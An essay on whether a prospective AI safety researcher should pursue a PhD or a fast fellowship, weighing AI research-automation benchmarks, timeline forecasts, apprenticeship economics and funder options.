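The top model, Claude Opus 5.5, was 2.3 times as efficient as that standard. This roughly means it needed 17 hours of computing to reach a score that took the best expert 40. The 95% interval is wide, from 1.15 to 4.37, because results varied a lot between tasks. The model's runs cost $282 on average, and the experts' cost $9,123.

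How fast AI is improving may matter more to the student than how good it is now. Since December 2025, the leading models' efficiency at reaching good results has doubled about every three months, compared with every 14 months before that. If a PhD made her twice as good at this kind of work, AI would make the same gain in three months at the recent pace. The models' final scores, ignoring how much computing they used, have doubled only every 14.6 months, with no sign of acceleration.

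People still do a lot of research work that TasteVal doesn't test. It gives the model a fixed problem, so it doesn't test whether the model can choose one worth solving. Its tasks also have quick, reliable scores, which many questions in AI safety lack. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four tasks, the efficiency of an earlier model, Opus 5.0, fell from 1.12 times the expert standard to 0.54, but four tasks are too few to be sure the drop is real.

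The models were also worse than the experts at judging whether an improvement was genuine. The strongest experts first measured how much results varied between identical runs, then ignored any improvement smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with a different random seed. Adam Gleave thinks a PhD instils habits like checking for this variation. The habit may keep some value for a while, though it seems developers could train it into a model fairly easily.

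None of the 540 AI submissions that Jaffe and Sherburn classified contained a genuinely new component, but neither did any of the experts' submissions, so the comparison doesn't show a human advantage in originality. About 72% of the experts' submissions combined published methods, 20% tuned a known recipe and 8% modified one. Forty GPU hours on a set problem may be a bad test of originality.

Models do much worse at judging ideas for safety research. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), a different test with a similar name, compared models' preferences with those of experienced safety researchers on 92 pairs of AI-written proposals for safety experiments. The best model, Fable 5, agreed with the researchers 60% of the time, while the researchers agreed with one another an estimated 77% of the time. Almost all the models scored close to chance.

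The comparison is a little unfair to the models. A commenter on *TASTE* pointed out that the researchers had discussed their disagreements and revised their scores, while the models could not. Before the discussions, the researchers' agreement was only 53%, barely above chance. Baig and colleagues raised it by keeping only judgements the researchers felt strongly about after discussion, and then only pairs whose scores clearly differed.

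That 53% is also a problem for anyone who hopes to learn taste from a mentor. Gleave's argument for the PhD depends on experienced researchers being able to see quickly whether an idea is promising. If two of them often disagree about which of two proposals is better, a student may be learning her adviser's preferences as much as judgment that would make her research more useful. However, the proposals may have been unusually hard to rank because the same model wrote all of them.

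Another test suggests that models are improving at the smaller decisions within a project. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes an internal experiment in which Claude chose the next step at difficult points in real research sessions. Its choice matched the human researcher's judgement 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. Anthropic's June report, *When AI builds itself*, still found large gaps in Claude's ability to choose goals.

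AI therefore seems likely to take over choosing experiments before choosing problems. This strengthens the case for a PhD less than it might seem to, because a PhD gives little practice at judging which problems matter for safety.

### How much research AI leads today

Anthropic has published the most detailed estimate of how much research AI already does. Claude led about a quarter of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from under 1% in February, according to *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* (Campbell, 2026). Leading a task means that Claude does most of it from a general instruction while a person supervises. Claude at least collaborated on more than 90% of the work but did none of it fully autonomously.

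According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), Anthropic grouped about 15,000 tasks from its internal records, documents and Slack messages from July into 542 categories at different levels of detail. Claude investigated how people did each kind of work, and a separate Claude model rated how much of it AI had automated. A model could easily overrate its own contribution, or misread what people did outside Slack and the documents. The rise from under 1% is probably more informative than the 26% figure, if the ratings were equally lenient in both months.

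By contrast, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*, Google DeepMind reported in October 2026 that its own AI progress had not sped up significantly, although AI wrote most of its production code. People still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. Its internal index of capabilities had risen at a steady rate, and the company attributed one new model's unusually high score to more computing power and organisational investment.

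A month later, the lab's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, sounded more impressed. In an interview published on 29 November, he called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities, according to *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (The News International, 2026). The article uses the term for AI that helps scientists design, train and debug its successors, which is much less than AI doing the research alone. His claim and the October report could both be true if AI helps a lot but the problems are also getting harder. The October report deserves more weight than an interview remark because it is based on measurements.

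METR's investigation at Anthropic found that AI was speeding up research but people were still needed. According to a summary by Globaia, the speed-up came mainly from AI helping researchers, and AI couldn't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training on its own. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that the estimated speed-up falls from about 2 times to 1.4 times when METR includes models from other companies. But METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would stop AI from speeding up research further over the next year.

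All this supports the employers' view of the next few years, since people who can direct AI well are getting more done. It is much weaker evidence about 2033. If the student starts a PhD next autumn, she will graduate almost seven years after Anthropic measured that 26%. People who are already senior, or who finish a PhD in 2027, will gain most from any period in which AI runs the experiments and people choose them. It is much less certain that this period will last long enough to benefit someone who only starts a PhD in 2027.

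### Who trains beginners when AI does their work?

Even if experienced researchers stay valuable, AI could make it harder to become one. Beginners usually get training in exchange for useful routine work. A law firm teaches a new graduate who reviews documents, and a professor teaches a student who runs experiments. If AI does that work more cheaply, a beginner has less to offer in return.

The economists Luis Garicano and Luis Rayo (2025) study when this exchange survives. In their model, an expert passes on knowledge gradually while the trainee works for less than her work is worth. AI lowers the value of the routine work she offers in return, but it can also make expertise more valuable, so she is willing to give up more to get it. Training survives if a fully trained person with AI produces more than *e* (about 2.7) times what AI can produce without that expertise. They call this ratio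 the "expertise leverage ratio".

Suppose a research lead with AI produces 10 units of work a year and AI alone produces 2. The ratio is 5, which is high enough for experts to keep training beginners. If AI improves so that a lead with AI produces 12 units and AI alone produces 5, the ratio falls to 2.4, which is too low for that, even though leads have become more productive.

TasteVal doesn't measure how experts with AI compare to AI alone, because its experts couldn't use AI to choose their experiments. If experts with AI did five times as well as AI alone, training more experts would still make sense, even though AI alone beats experts without it. Nobody seems to have made this comparison for safety research.

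Uncertainty about transformative AI makes such apprenticeships harder to sustain. In a simplified example, a trainee can either earn an untrained person's income from now on, or work unpaid for some years and then earn an expert's income. If expertise multiplies her income by 2.7 and she discounts the future by 10% a year, she would accept up to ten unpaid years. Adding the yearly chance that transformative AI ends her career shortens that to about six years if the median time until this happens is ten years, and to three if the median is three years.

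*Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge* (Ide, 2025) models what happens to an economy when beginners lose this work. In the model, novices do routine tasks alongside experts and learn from the best one they meet, unless they have a better idea of their own. Much of what they learn is tacit knowledge, practical insight that is hard to write down and mostly picked up by watching what works. Employers automate too much of the routine work because they gain from it immediately but don't bear the full harm to later generations. If automation goes far enough, tacit knowledge slowly disappears and growth stops.

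The reduction in annual growth, in percentage points, is

100 × (1 + *g*) × [1 − (1 − *ax*^(1/*θ*))^(*θ*/*T*)]

where *g* is normal growth, *a* is the share of entry-level tasks that AI automates, *x* is the share of growth that comes from passing on tacit knowledge, *θ* describes how much experts differ in skill, and *T* is how many years people spend as novices and then again as experts. Ide uses 2% for *g*, 65% for *x*, 0.5 for *θ* and 20 years for *T*. Automating 5% of entry-level tasks then lowers American growth per person by about 0.05 percentage points a year, and automating 30% lowers it by about 0.35.

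Those small losses accumulate. In the 30% case, Ide assumes AI also brings a one-time productivity gain of 7%. The slower growth cancels that gain within 20 years, and by 2100 it leaves output about 14% below what it would have been without AI. He describes these as back-of-the-envelope figures, and they leave out any new ideas AI might contribute.

AI safety has much less time for such losses to build up. In Ide's formula, automating 30% of tasks lowers output by about 6.5% per generation, however long a generation lasts. If researchers spend five years as juniors and five as seniors, two generations would pass in ten years and the field would lose roughly 13% of its output. That loss matters, but someone whose median AI timeline is ten years could reasonably accept it if AI made everyone much more productive in the meantime.

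### When donors pay for the training

These models assume that beginners must pay for their own training, but in AI safety a donor or company often pays. Ide suggests that governments could respond to lost apprenticeships by subsidising mentoring and training, and AI safety donors already do something very similar. A fellowship can therefore continue even if a fellow's routine work becomes worthless.

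But donors' money doesn't fully replace the research help that beginners used to give mentors. MATS mentors volunteer their time, and many presumably do it partly because fellows produce research on their agendas. The $19,200 stipend for a twelve-week fellowship would pay for about 68 AI runs at TasteVal's average cost. A mentor who could have those runs instead might still take a fellow because she wants to help the field, hopes to hire the fellow later, or enjoys teaching. If she doesn't take one, more stipends won't help, because the field is short of supervisors rather than fellows. Donors might then have to pay mentors or their employers for the time.

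Garicano and Rayo's model seems to fit companies and university labs better. A professor who pays a student from a research grant usually needs the student's results to win the next grant. If AI agents can produce those results, she may take fewer students or expect them to arrive with more skills. A large AI company has more reason than a small non-profit to keep training people, because it is more likely to retain the good ones.

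Some entry-level work may not teach much, and Ide notes that automating tasks with no learning value doesn't hurt growth. A beginner who spends a month fixing broken software may learn little about which questions matter, so she would lose almost nothing if an agent fixed it for her. She might lose more if the agent also analysed her failed experiments, because working out why a result looks odd helps people develop research taste.

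### Does AI help people learn faster?

AI could shorten training by giving beginners much quicker feedback. If coding agents cut the time to test an idea from Gleave's figure of six months to one month, a student could test 60 ideas instead of 10 in five years. Someone who became a good lead in three years this way would have less reason to do a PhD, since universities are unlikely to shorten the degree just because students learn faster.

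Models can also predict experimental results to some extent. Jaffe and Sherburn asked them to forecast the scores of 1,173 experiments before seeing the outcomes. The models closed about half the gap between a naive guess and the best prediction that random variation allows. A student could therefore ask a model whether an experiment is likely to work, as she would ask an adviser, and learn from comparing its answer with her own. The TASTE results suggest she should trust its opinion much less on whether a safety project is worth doing.

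But people who work faster with AI don't necessarily learn faster. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) randomly assigned 52 mostly junior programmers to learn an unfamiliar software library with or without an AI assistant. The group with AI wasn't significantly faster and scored 50% on a quiz afterwards, compared with 67% for the others. People who asked the AI to explain concepts did better than those who let it write the code. A fellow who lets agents do everything may also learn less, although an hour with a new library is very different from five years of research.

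The design of the AI tool also matters. In *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning*, Bastani and colleagues (2025) gave nearly a thousand Turkish high school students math practice problems. Students with an ordinary chatbot solved 48% more problems than students without AI, but did 17% worse on an exam taken without AI. A version that gave hints instead of answers improved practice scores by 127% and mostly avoided the harm, though it didn't raise exam scores. Both chatbots used a much weaker model than those available now.

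Ide also describes a preprint by Kosmyna and colleagues (2025), who found lower mental engagement and weaker connectivity between brain regions in people who consistently used AI to write essays. This is only indirect evidence about research skills. In Ide's own model, a novice has less reason to learn skills if AI can later make up for her not having learned them.

There seems to be no good study yet of whether AI shortens the time from a first research project to leading a team. The experiments measure learning over hours or weeks, and today's agents are too new for anyone to have trained with them from beginner to senior researcher. A student could test part of this on herself during a fellowship by predicting each result before the agent runs the experiment, and by choosing the next step before asking the agent. If her predictions don't improve over the fellowship, she probably isn't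 learning to do the research that the agent is doing.

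## How can people and funders hedge between slow and fast training?

The student can't do much to hedge on her own. If she thinks transformative AI could come in either 2029 or 2037, half a PhD would leave her badly prepared for both. But a field with hundreds of newcomers can send some down the slow route and others down the fast one.

Suppose 100 newcomers all agree that there is a 40% chance of 2029 and a 60% chance of 2037. For simplicity, assume that only former fellows can help in 2029 and that only PhD graduates have the skills the field needs in 2037. If every newcomer prepares for the more likely date, all 100 start PhDs, and there is a 40% chance that none of them can help. The first ten people ready for 2029 would probably achieve more than the last ten of the 100 ready for 2037, even though each newcomer's choice looks sensible by itself.

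If the value of a group rises with the logarithm of its size, the best split of 100 newcomers matches the odds, with 40 in fellowships and 60 in PhDs. If the early case matters twice as much, 57 should take fellowships. The best split also depends heavily on who is already in the field. If the two cases matter equally but 50 people are already ready for 2029 and 10 are preparing for 2037, only 14 of the newcomers should take fellowships.

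Former fellows would still be useful in 2037, so the real share of fellowships should be higher than in this example. Two students with the same forecast can reasonably choose different routes. Ord told Wiblin that governments and the safety community should make sure somebody is preparing for each plausible date, but that each individual doesn't need to prepare for them all. He sees nothing wrong with people betting on one date, as long as they don't treat it as certain and want everyone else to make the same bet.

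### Who should prepare for which date?

People often propose dividing the work by seniority. Those who already work at the leading AI companies or in key government posts would concentrate on very short timelines, and high-school students on longer ones, even if both groups have the same forecast. A researcher at an AI company may be able to change how her employer tests a model next month. A sixteen-year-old can't, but she could have a PhD by the late 2030s.

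Benjamin Todd's career advice from May 2026 is similar. He describes three timelines for AI that outperforms people at most tasks. In the shortest, it arrives by 2029. In the longest, progress stalls for decades, and the third lies in between. He doesn't think everyone has to bet on the shortest, because a senior official has much more influence today than a new graduate.

For people who want to start soon, Todd recommends a transition of about three months. They read the basics, take a short course and settle on a type of work. Then they ask people at organisations they like what makes a strong candidate, apply widely, and produce one piece of work to show employers. For longer timelines, he favours skills that complement AI or are hard to automate, and he expects people to keep switching to whichever skills are most valuable at the time.

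The student is somewhere in the middle. Based on seniority alone, she would do the PhD, but an offer from a strong safety team would give her some influence within months. A strict division by seniority is also flawed because young people need experienced ones to teach them. Some senior researchers therefore have to spend part of their time preparing for the later dates.

### Is the field betting too heavily on early arrival?

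Ord thinks governments, academics and civil society should do more to prepare for early arrival. In *Broad Timelines*, he suspects that people who already work on AI risk focus too much on early arrival. They already hedge strongly against it, and may even be betting on it. He suspects this because he sees many more appeals for work aimed at very short timelines than at long ones, but he isn't sure, because nobody can see the whole portfolio of work.

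One commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum version of the essay doubts that the field is hedging well. Much of its research on problems other than alignment assumes there will be years to use the results, and almost none of it covers what to do if there won't be. The commenter would like more work on slowing AI down. A successful slowdown would also give people more time to finish slow training.

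Ord's guess that a best option needing five to ten years stays best about half the time dates from March 2026. To see how the November forecast changes it, compare a long project with something useful that the same person could finish by the end of 2027. The table shows how many times better the long project has to be, if its whole benefit comes at the end:

| Forecast | Project that ends in 2031 | Project that ends in 2036 |
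|---|---|---|
| Ord, March 2026 | 1.2 | 1.7 |
| November update, with later years following Kokotajlo's older forecast | 1.9 | 3.3 |
| November update, with half the remaining probability in 2028 | 3.3 | 6.0 |

The middle row is probably too favorable to long projects. Lifland and colleagues calculate that AI is already speeding up Anthropic's research as much as it does five months from now in the *AI 2027* scenario. People who believe that would expect a lot to happen in 2028.

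Ord doesn't explain how he arrived at half, so updating that figure requires an assumption about how much better people's best long options usually are than their quick ones. A project that ends in mid-2034 has to be 1.4 times as good as the quick one on his forecast, and about 2.6 times as good on the middle row. Suppose a quarter of long options are at least twice as good as the quick alternative, a ninth are at least three times as good, and so on. Then about half are at least 1.4 times as good, which matches Ord's guess, but only about 15% are at least 2.6 times as good.

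He also sees the present neglect of AI safety as a reason against long projects, which raises the bar on any forecast. If the bar is 3 on his forecast and half of long options clear it, then about a third still clear the bar of 5.4 on the middle row. So someone who accepts the November update might expect a long option to remain the best choice between 15% and 35% of the time. That would be a big change in advice for the average person, but many people should still do long projects.

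Another Forum commenter thinks most people, or at least most of the best ones, should concentrate on short timelines. When Ord published, this commenter gave a 25% chance that AI would fully automate AI research within two and a half years, and 50% within five. Like Levin, they think work has more effect if AI comes soon. They also expect urgent work to remain useful if AI comes late, and think work aimed at distant dates transfers less well to short timelines.

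Training research leads is long-timeline work that can't wait until it is clear that there is time. Someone who starts a five-year PhD in January 2027 has five years to work as a lead before January 2037, while someone who waits until January 2030 has two. People sometimes suggest doing short-timeline work now and leaving long-timeline work for later. That does make sense for a study of what AI policy should look like in 2037, which someone could write in 2035 with much better information.

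Ord advises people with long plans to depend less on the details of today's world. By 2035, a burst bubble could have changed which AI companies lead, and double-digit unemployment could have changed what voters want from AI policy. He suggests spending less time on daily AI news and avoiding predictions that would discredit the field if nothing dramatic happened for years. He told Wiblin that worthwhile long projects include developing alternatives to current alignment methods. These alternatives would make a good PhD topic, since fellows mostly work on current models and somebody should prepare in case current methods fail.

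### A staged plan for the December graduate

The student can't take both routes at once, but she can delay choosing between them, and some ways of delaying require her to give up very little.

| Plan | What it keeps open | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Apply to both now | Either route in 2027 | Some weeks of work and about $80 per university |
| Fellowship in summer 2027, PhD in the autumn | Both, with a summer of evidence | The 6- or 12-month fellowship extension |
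| Defer the PhD to 2028 | The extension or a job | Graduating a year later; the adviser or the money may be gone |
| Start the PhD, take leave if needed | A place to return to | Usually the stipend, and momentum on the thesis |
| PhD under a supervisor who works on safety | Useful work before graduation | A smaller choice of advisers |

Applying to both PhDs and fellowships is almost certainly right. Many PhD deadlines fall in the next ten days, and if she misses them she can't start until autumn 2028. That delay would reduce the value of the PhD by about 7% with a ten-year median timeline and about 21% with a three-year one. She also can't count on a fellowship. Larkin cites acceptance rates of 3–10% at the selective full-time programmes, around 20% at part-time remote ones, and 1.6% for the Anthropic Fellows Program. Five applications with a 5% chance each would give her a 23% chance of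 at least one place if the results were independent, but her real chance is probably lower because the programmes look for similar things. She doesn't have to wait for summer to start a fellowship, since the Iliad Fellowship is taking applications until 16 December for a February cohort.

If she gets offers from both a PhD program and MATS, she would have to accept the PhD first, because American universities usually want an answer by 15 April and MATS begins on 1 June. She would then tell her adviser about the fellowship, and withdraw from the PhD over the summer if the fellowship changed her mind. The hardest choice would come in late August, when the PhD and the fellowship extension start within weeks of each other.

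Deferring would let her take the extension and see how 2027 ends. Suppose she gives the November update half the weight and Ord and the LEAP experts a quarter each. The chance that AI arrives before a PhD ending in May 2033 is then 52%. If 2027 passes without TED-AI, the November update's weight would fall to about a third. The chance that AI arrives before a deferred PhD ends in May 2034 would be about 38%, so she would start with better odds of finishing first than she has today.

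But she could learn the same thing by starting the PhD in September 2027 and reconsidering in January. If AI then looked very close, she would have lost about four months. So deferring is worth it mainly when the extension or job is itself very good, or when she doubts she would leave the PhD once she had started. Universities have different rules on deferral and leave, so it makes sense to ask before she accepts.

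A student can also hedge by choosing an adviser who works on safety, because she would then be doing useful research even if advanced AI arrived before she graduated. But she shouldn't choose a distracted or careless adviser just because the topic is right. Outside funding gives her more advisers to choose from, because she depends less on what their grants will pay for.

### What should make her switch?

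She can work out in advance how short her median would have to become before leaving a PhD made sense. Under the simple model, with the same chance of arrival each year and no credit for research done as a student, she should leave if her median falls below

extra years needed to finish ÷ log₂(gain from finishing)

where the gain is how many times more productive she would be if she finished. Suppose the whole PhD is worth a gain of 1.5. At the start, finishing takes 5.4 years longer than a fellowship, so the PhD makes sense only if her median is above about nine years. After three years, finishing takes about 2.2 years longer than leaving for a six-month fellowship. If most of the gain comes at the end, from the degree and a finished body of work, she should then leave only if her median is under four years. If she has gained skill evenly all along, the figure is still about eight years,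 because she would take most of the benefit with her.

So a student should leave readily if she has already learned most of what her adviser can teach, and be more reluctant if she is close to finishing something important. Some evidence should prompt her to redo the calculation at once:

- An AI company has a Superhuman AI Researcher, or outside evaluators find that AI research has sped up well beyond METR's estimate of about two times. Either would favour leaving, if a safety team has work for her that AI can't do.
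- 2027 ends without a Superhuman AI Researcher, or governments agree on a real slowdown. Either would favour slow training, including for a former fellow who hadn't planned on a PhD.
- Her adviser leaves, or stops having time for her.
- A mentor wants to pursue an idea that was hers. This would suggest that she could become a lead, though it doesn't show that she needs a PhD to do it.
- After a year of fellowship and work, she still depends on others for every project. She would then need a job or PhD that gave her practice at choosing questions.

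It would help to write these down before she starts, and to agree on a date for reviewing them with someone who doesn't supervise her. A forecast that moves by a few months isn't a good reason to change course, because a student who had changed plans with every update from the AI Futures Project since 2025 would have spent much of that time on applications.

### What funders can buy, and how soon it pays off

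A funder can hedge far more easily than a student, because it can pay for several kinds of training at once. The table assumes that the money goes out in mid-2027:

| Spending | First benefit | New research leads | Effect on safety supervisors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research managers | Within months | A few more from about 2032 | Frees some of their time |
| Paying for mentors' time | Within months | More from about 2032 | Moves time from research to teaching |
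| Longer fellowships | Within a year | Perhaps a few by 2030 | Uses mentors for 6–12 more months |
| Recruiting senior people | Weeks to months | From 2028 or 2029 | Uses half a year to two years per recruit |
| PhDs | After a year or two of study | From about 2033 | Uses mostly professors |

If transformative AI comes in early 2029, only the money spent on PhDs will be mostly wasted. If it comes in 2037, PhD students who start this autumn will have had their doctorates for almost four years, and some will have students of their own.

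Slow and fast training differ less in price than one might expect. A MATS fellow's stipend for a full year would be about $83,000 at the $1,600 a week that MATS gives, or $65,000 at the $1,250 that Larkin lists. The Future of Life Institute's PhD fellowship pays for five years, with up to $40,000 a year for the stipend and $10,000 a year for research costs, according to Oregon State University's *AI Existential Safety PhD Fellowship 2026*. The total is up to $250,000 per student before tuition. A million dollars would pay for 12 to 15 fellow-years, four PhDs, or three to six years of a MATS resident's salary.

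Paying mentors makes sense only if it frees more of their time for mentoring. If a researcher costs $400,000 a year and her employer would release her one day a week, a funder could cover that day for $80,000 a year, and she could supervise two juniors with a tenth of her time each. A bonus for mentors who already work full weeks would achieve much less. Research managers look like the safest people to fund, since they help on any timeline, although good ones are hard to find.

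### What funders pay for in 2026

Coefficient Giving, the largest funder in the field, is already planning for several AI timelines. Its spring hiring notice lists a Short Timelines Special Projects team and a capacity-building team. In the notice, it expects to make about $1 billion in grants in 2026 across AI and biological risks. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a post by one of its staff, gives about the same figure for AI alone, so the split between AI and biological risks is unclear.

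Coefficient Giving's *Career development and transition funding* still pays for slow training, such as PhDs and master's degrees, as well as for months of independent study. It would also consider funding a year's sabbatical for a professor who wants to explore AI safety. Applications are open with no end date, and the staff try to answer within six weeks. They prefer to fund people for whom the money would make a difference, including students whose existing funding restricts their topic or requires them to teach. The student could therefore apply even if a university had offered her a stipend.

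Other money goes to organisations and projects. Grants in Coefficient Giving's capacity-building programme average around $300,000, often over several years, according to UC Santa Cruz's *Open call*. In September, Coefficient Giving also launched *Project Tailwind*, a call for founders of ambitious safety initiatives. Schmidt Sciences offered grants from under $1 million to over $5 million for technical research, according to *Request for Proposal, Science of Trustworthy AI (2026)*. Those projects last one to three years, so a professor would need at least two in a row to fund a new PhD student to completion. The Cooperative AI Foundation supports students who work on problems between multiple AI systems, and *PhD Fellowship, Cooperative AI (2026)* lists computing budgets and early access to new models among the benefits. Those two benefits would ease two of the main drawbacks of a university.

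These funders can afford both slow and fast training. Starting 100 new safety PhDs every year would cost about $25 million a year before tuition, or 2.5% of Coefficient Giving's $1 billion. Staff time is a tighter limit. The post about grantmakers estimates that a new one moves over $30 million in the first year, and spending that much on PhDs would mean approving about 120 of them. It also describes how, as timelines shortened, the team shifted towards finding founders for new projects, which takes much more staff time per dollar, and closed an open call for proposals to make room. Coefficient Giving can hire only so many early-career grantmakers before it needs more experienced managers, so it has its own shortage of senior people. Funders could keep slow training going without using much staff time by giving a lump sum to an existing PhD fellowship and letting it choose the students.

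The bigger threat to slow training may be a loss of funding. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, reports that Coefficient Giving's chief executive, Alexander Berger, expects AI wealth to add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy for all causes if Anthropic and OpenAI go public. Anthropic has since done so. But Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, asks what happens if the AI companies lose about 80% of their value within two years, and suspects that the field's main donors have much of their wealth tied to AI. One person who commented on a draft asked Claude how likely such a fall was and got an answer of 10%, but would have guessed higher.

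Another suggested that a crash might not matter much, since money would be worth less in that world, but that seems wrong for PhDs. A crash would probably come with slower AI progress, and in that case the field would need research leads in the late 2030s. If donors pay for PhDs one year at a time, students could lose their stipends just as their training became more valuable. A donor could avoid this by setting aside all five years' money at the start, in something other than AI shares, and taking back what is left if a student leaves early.
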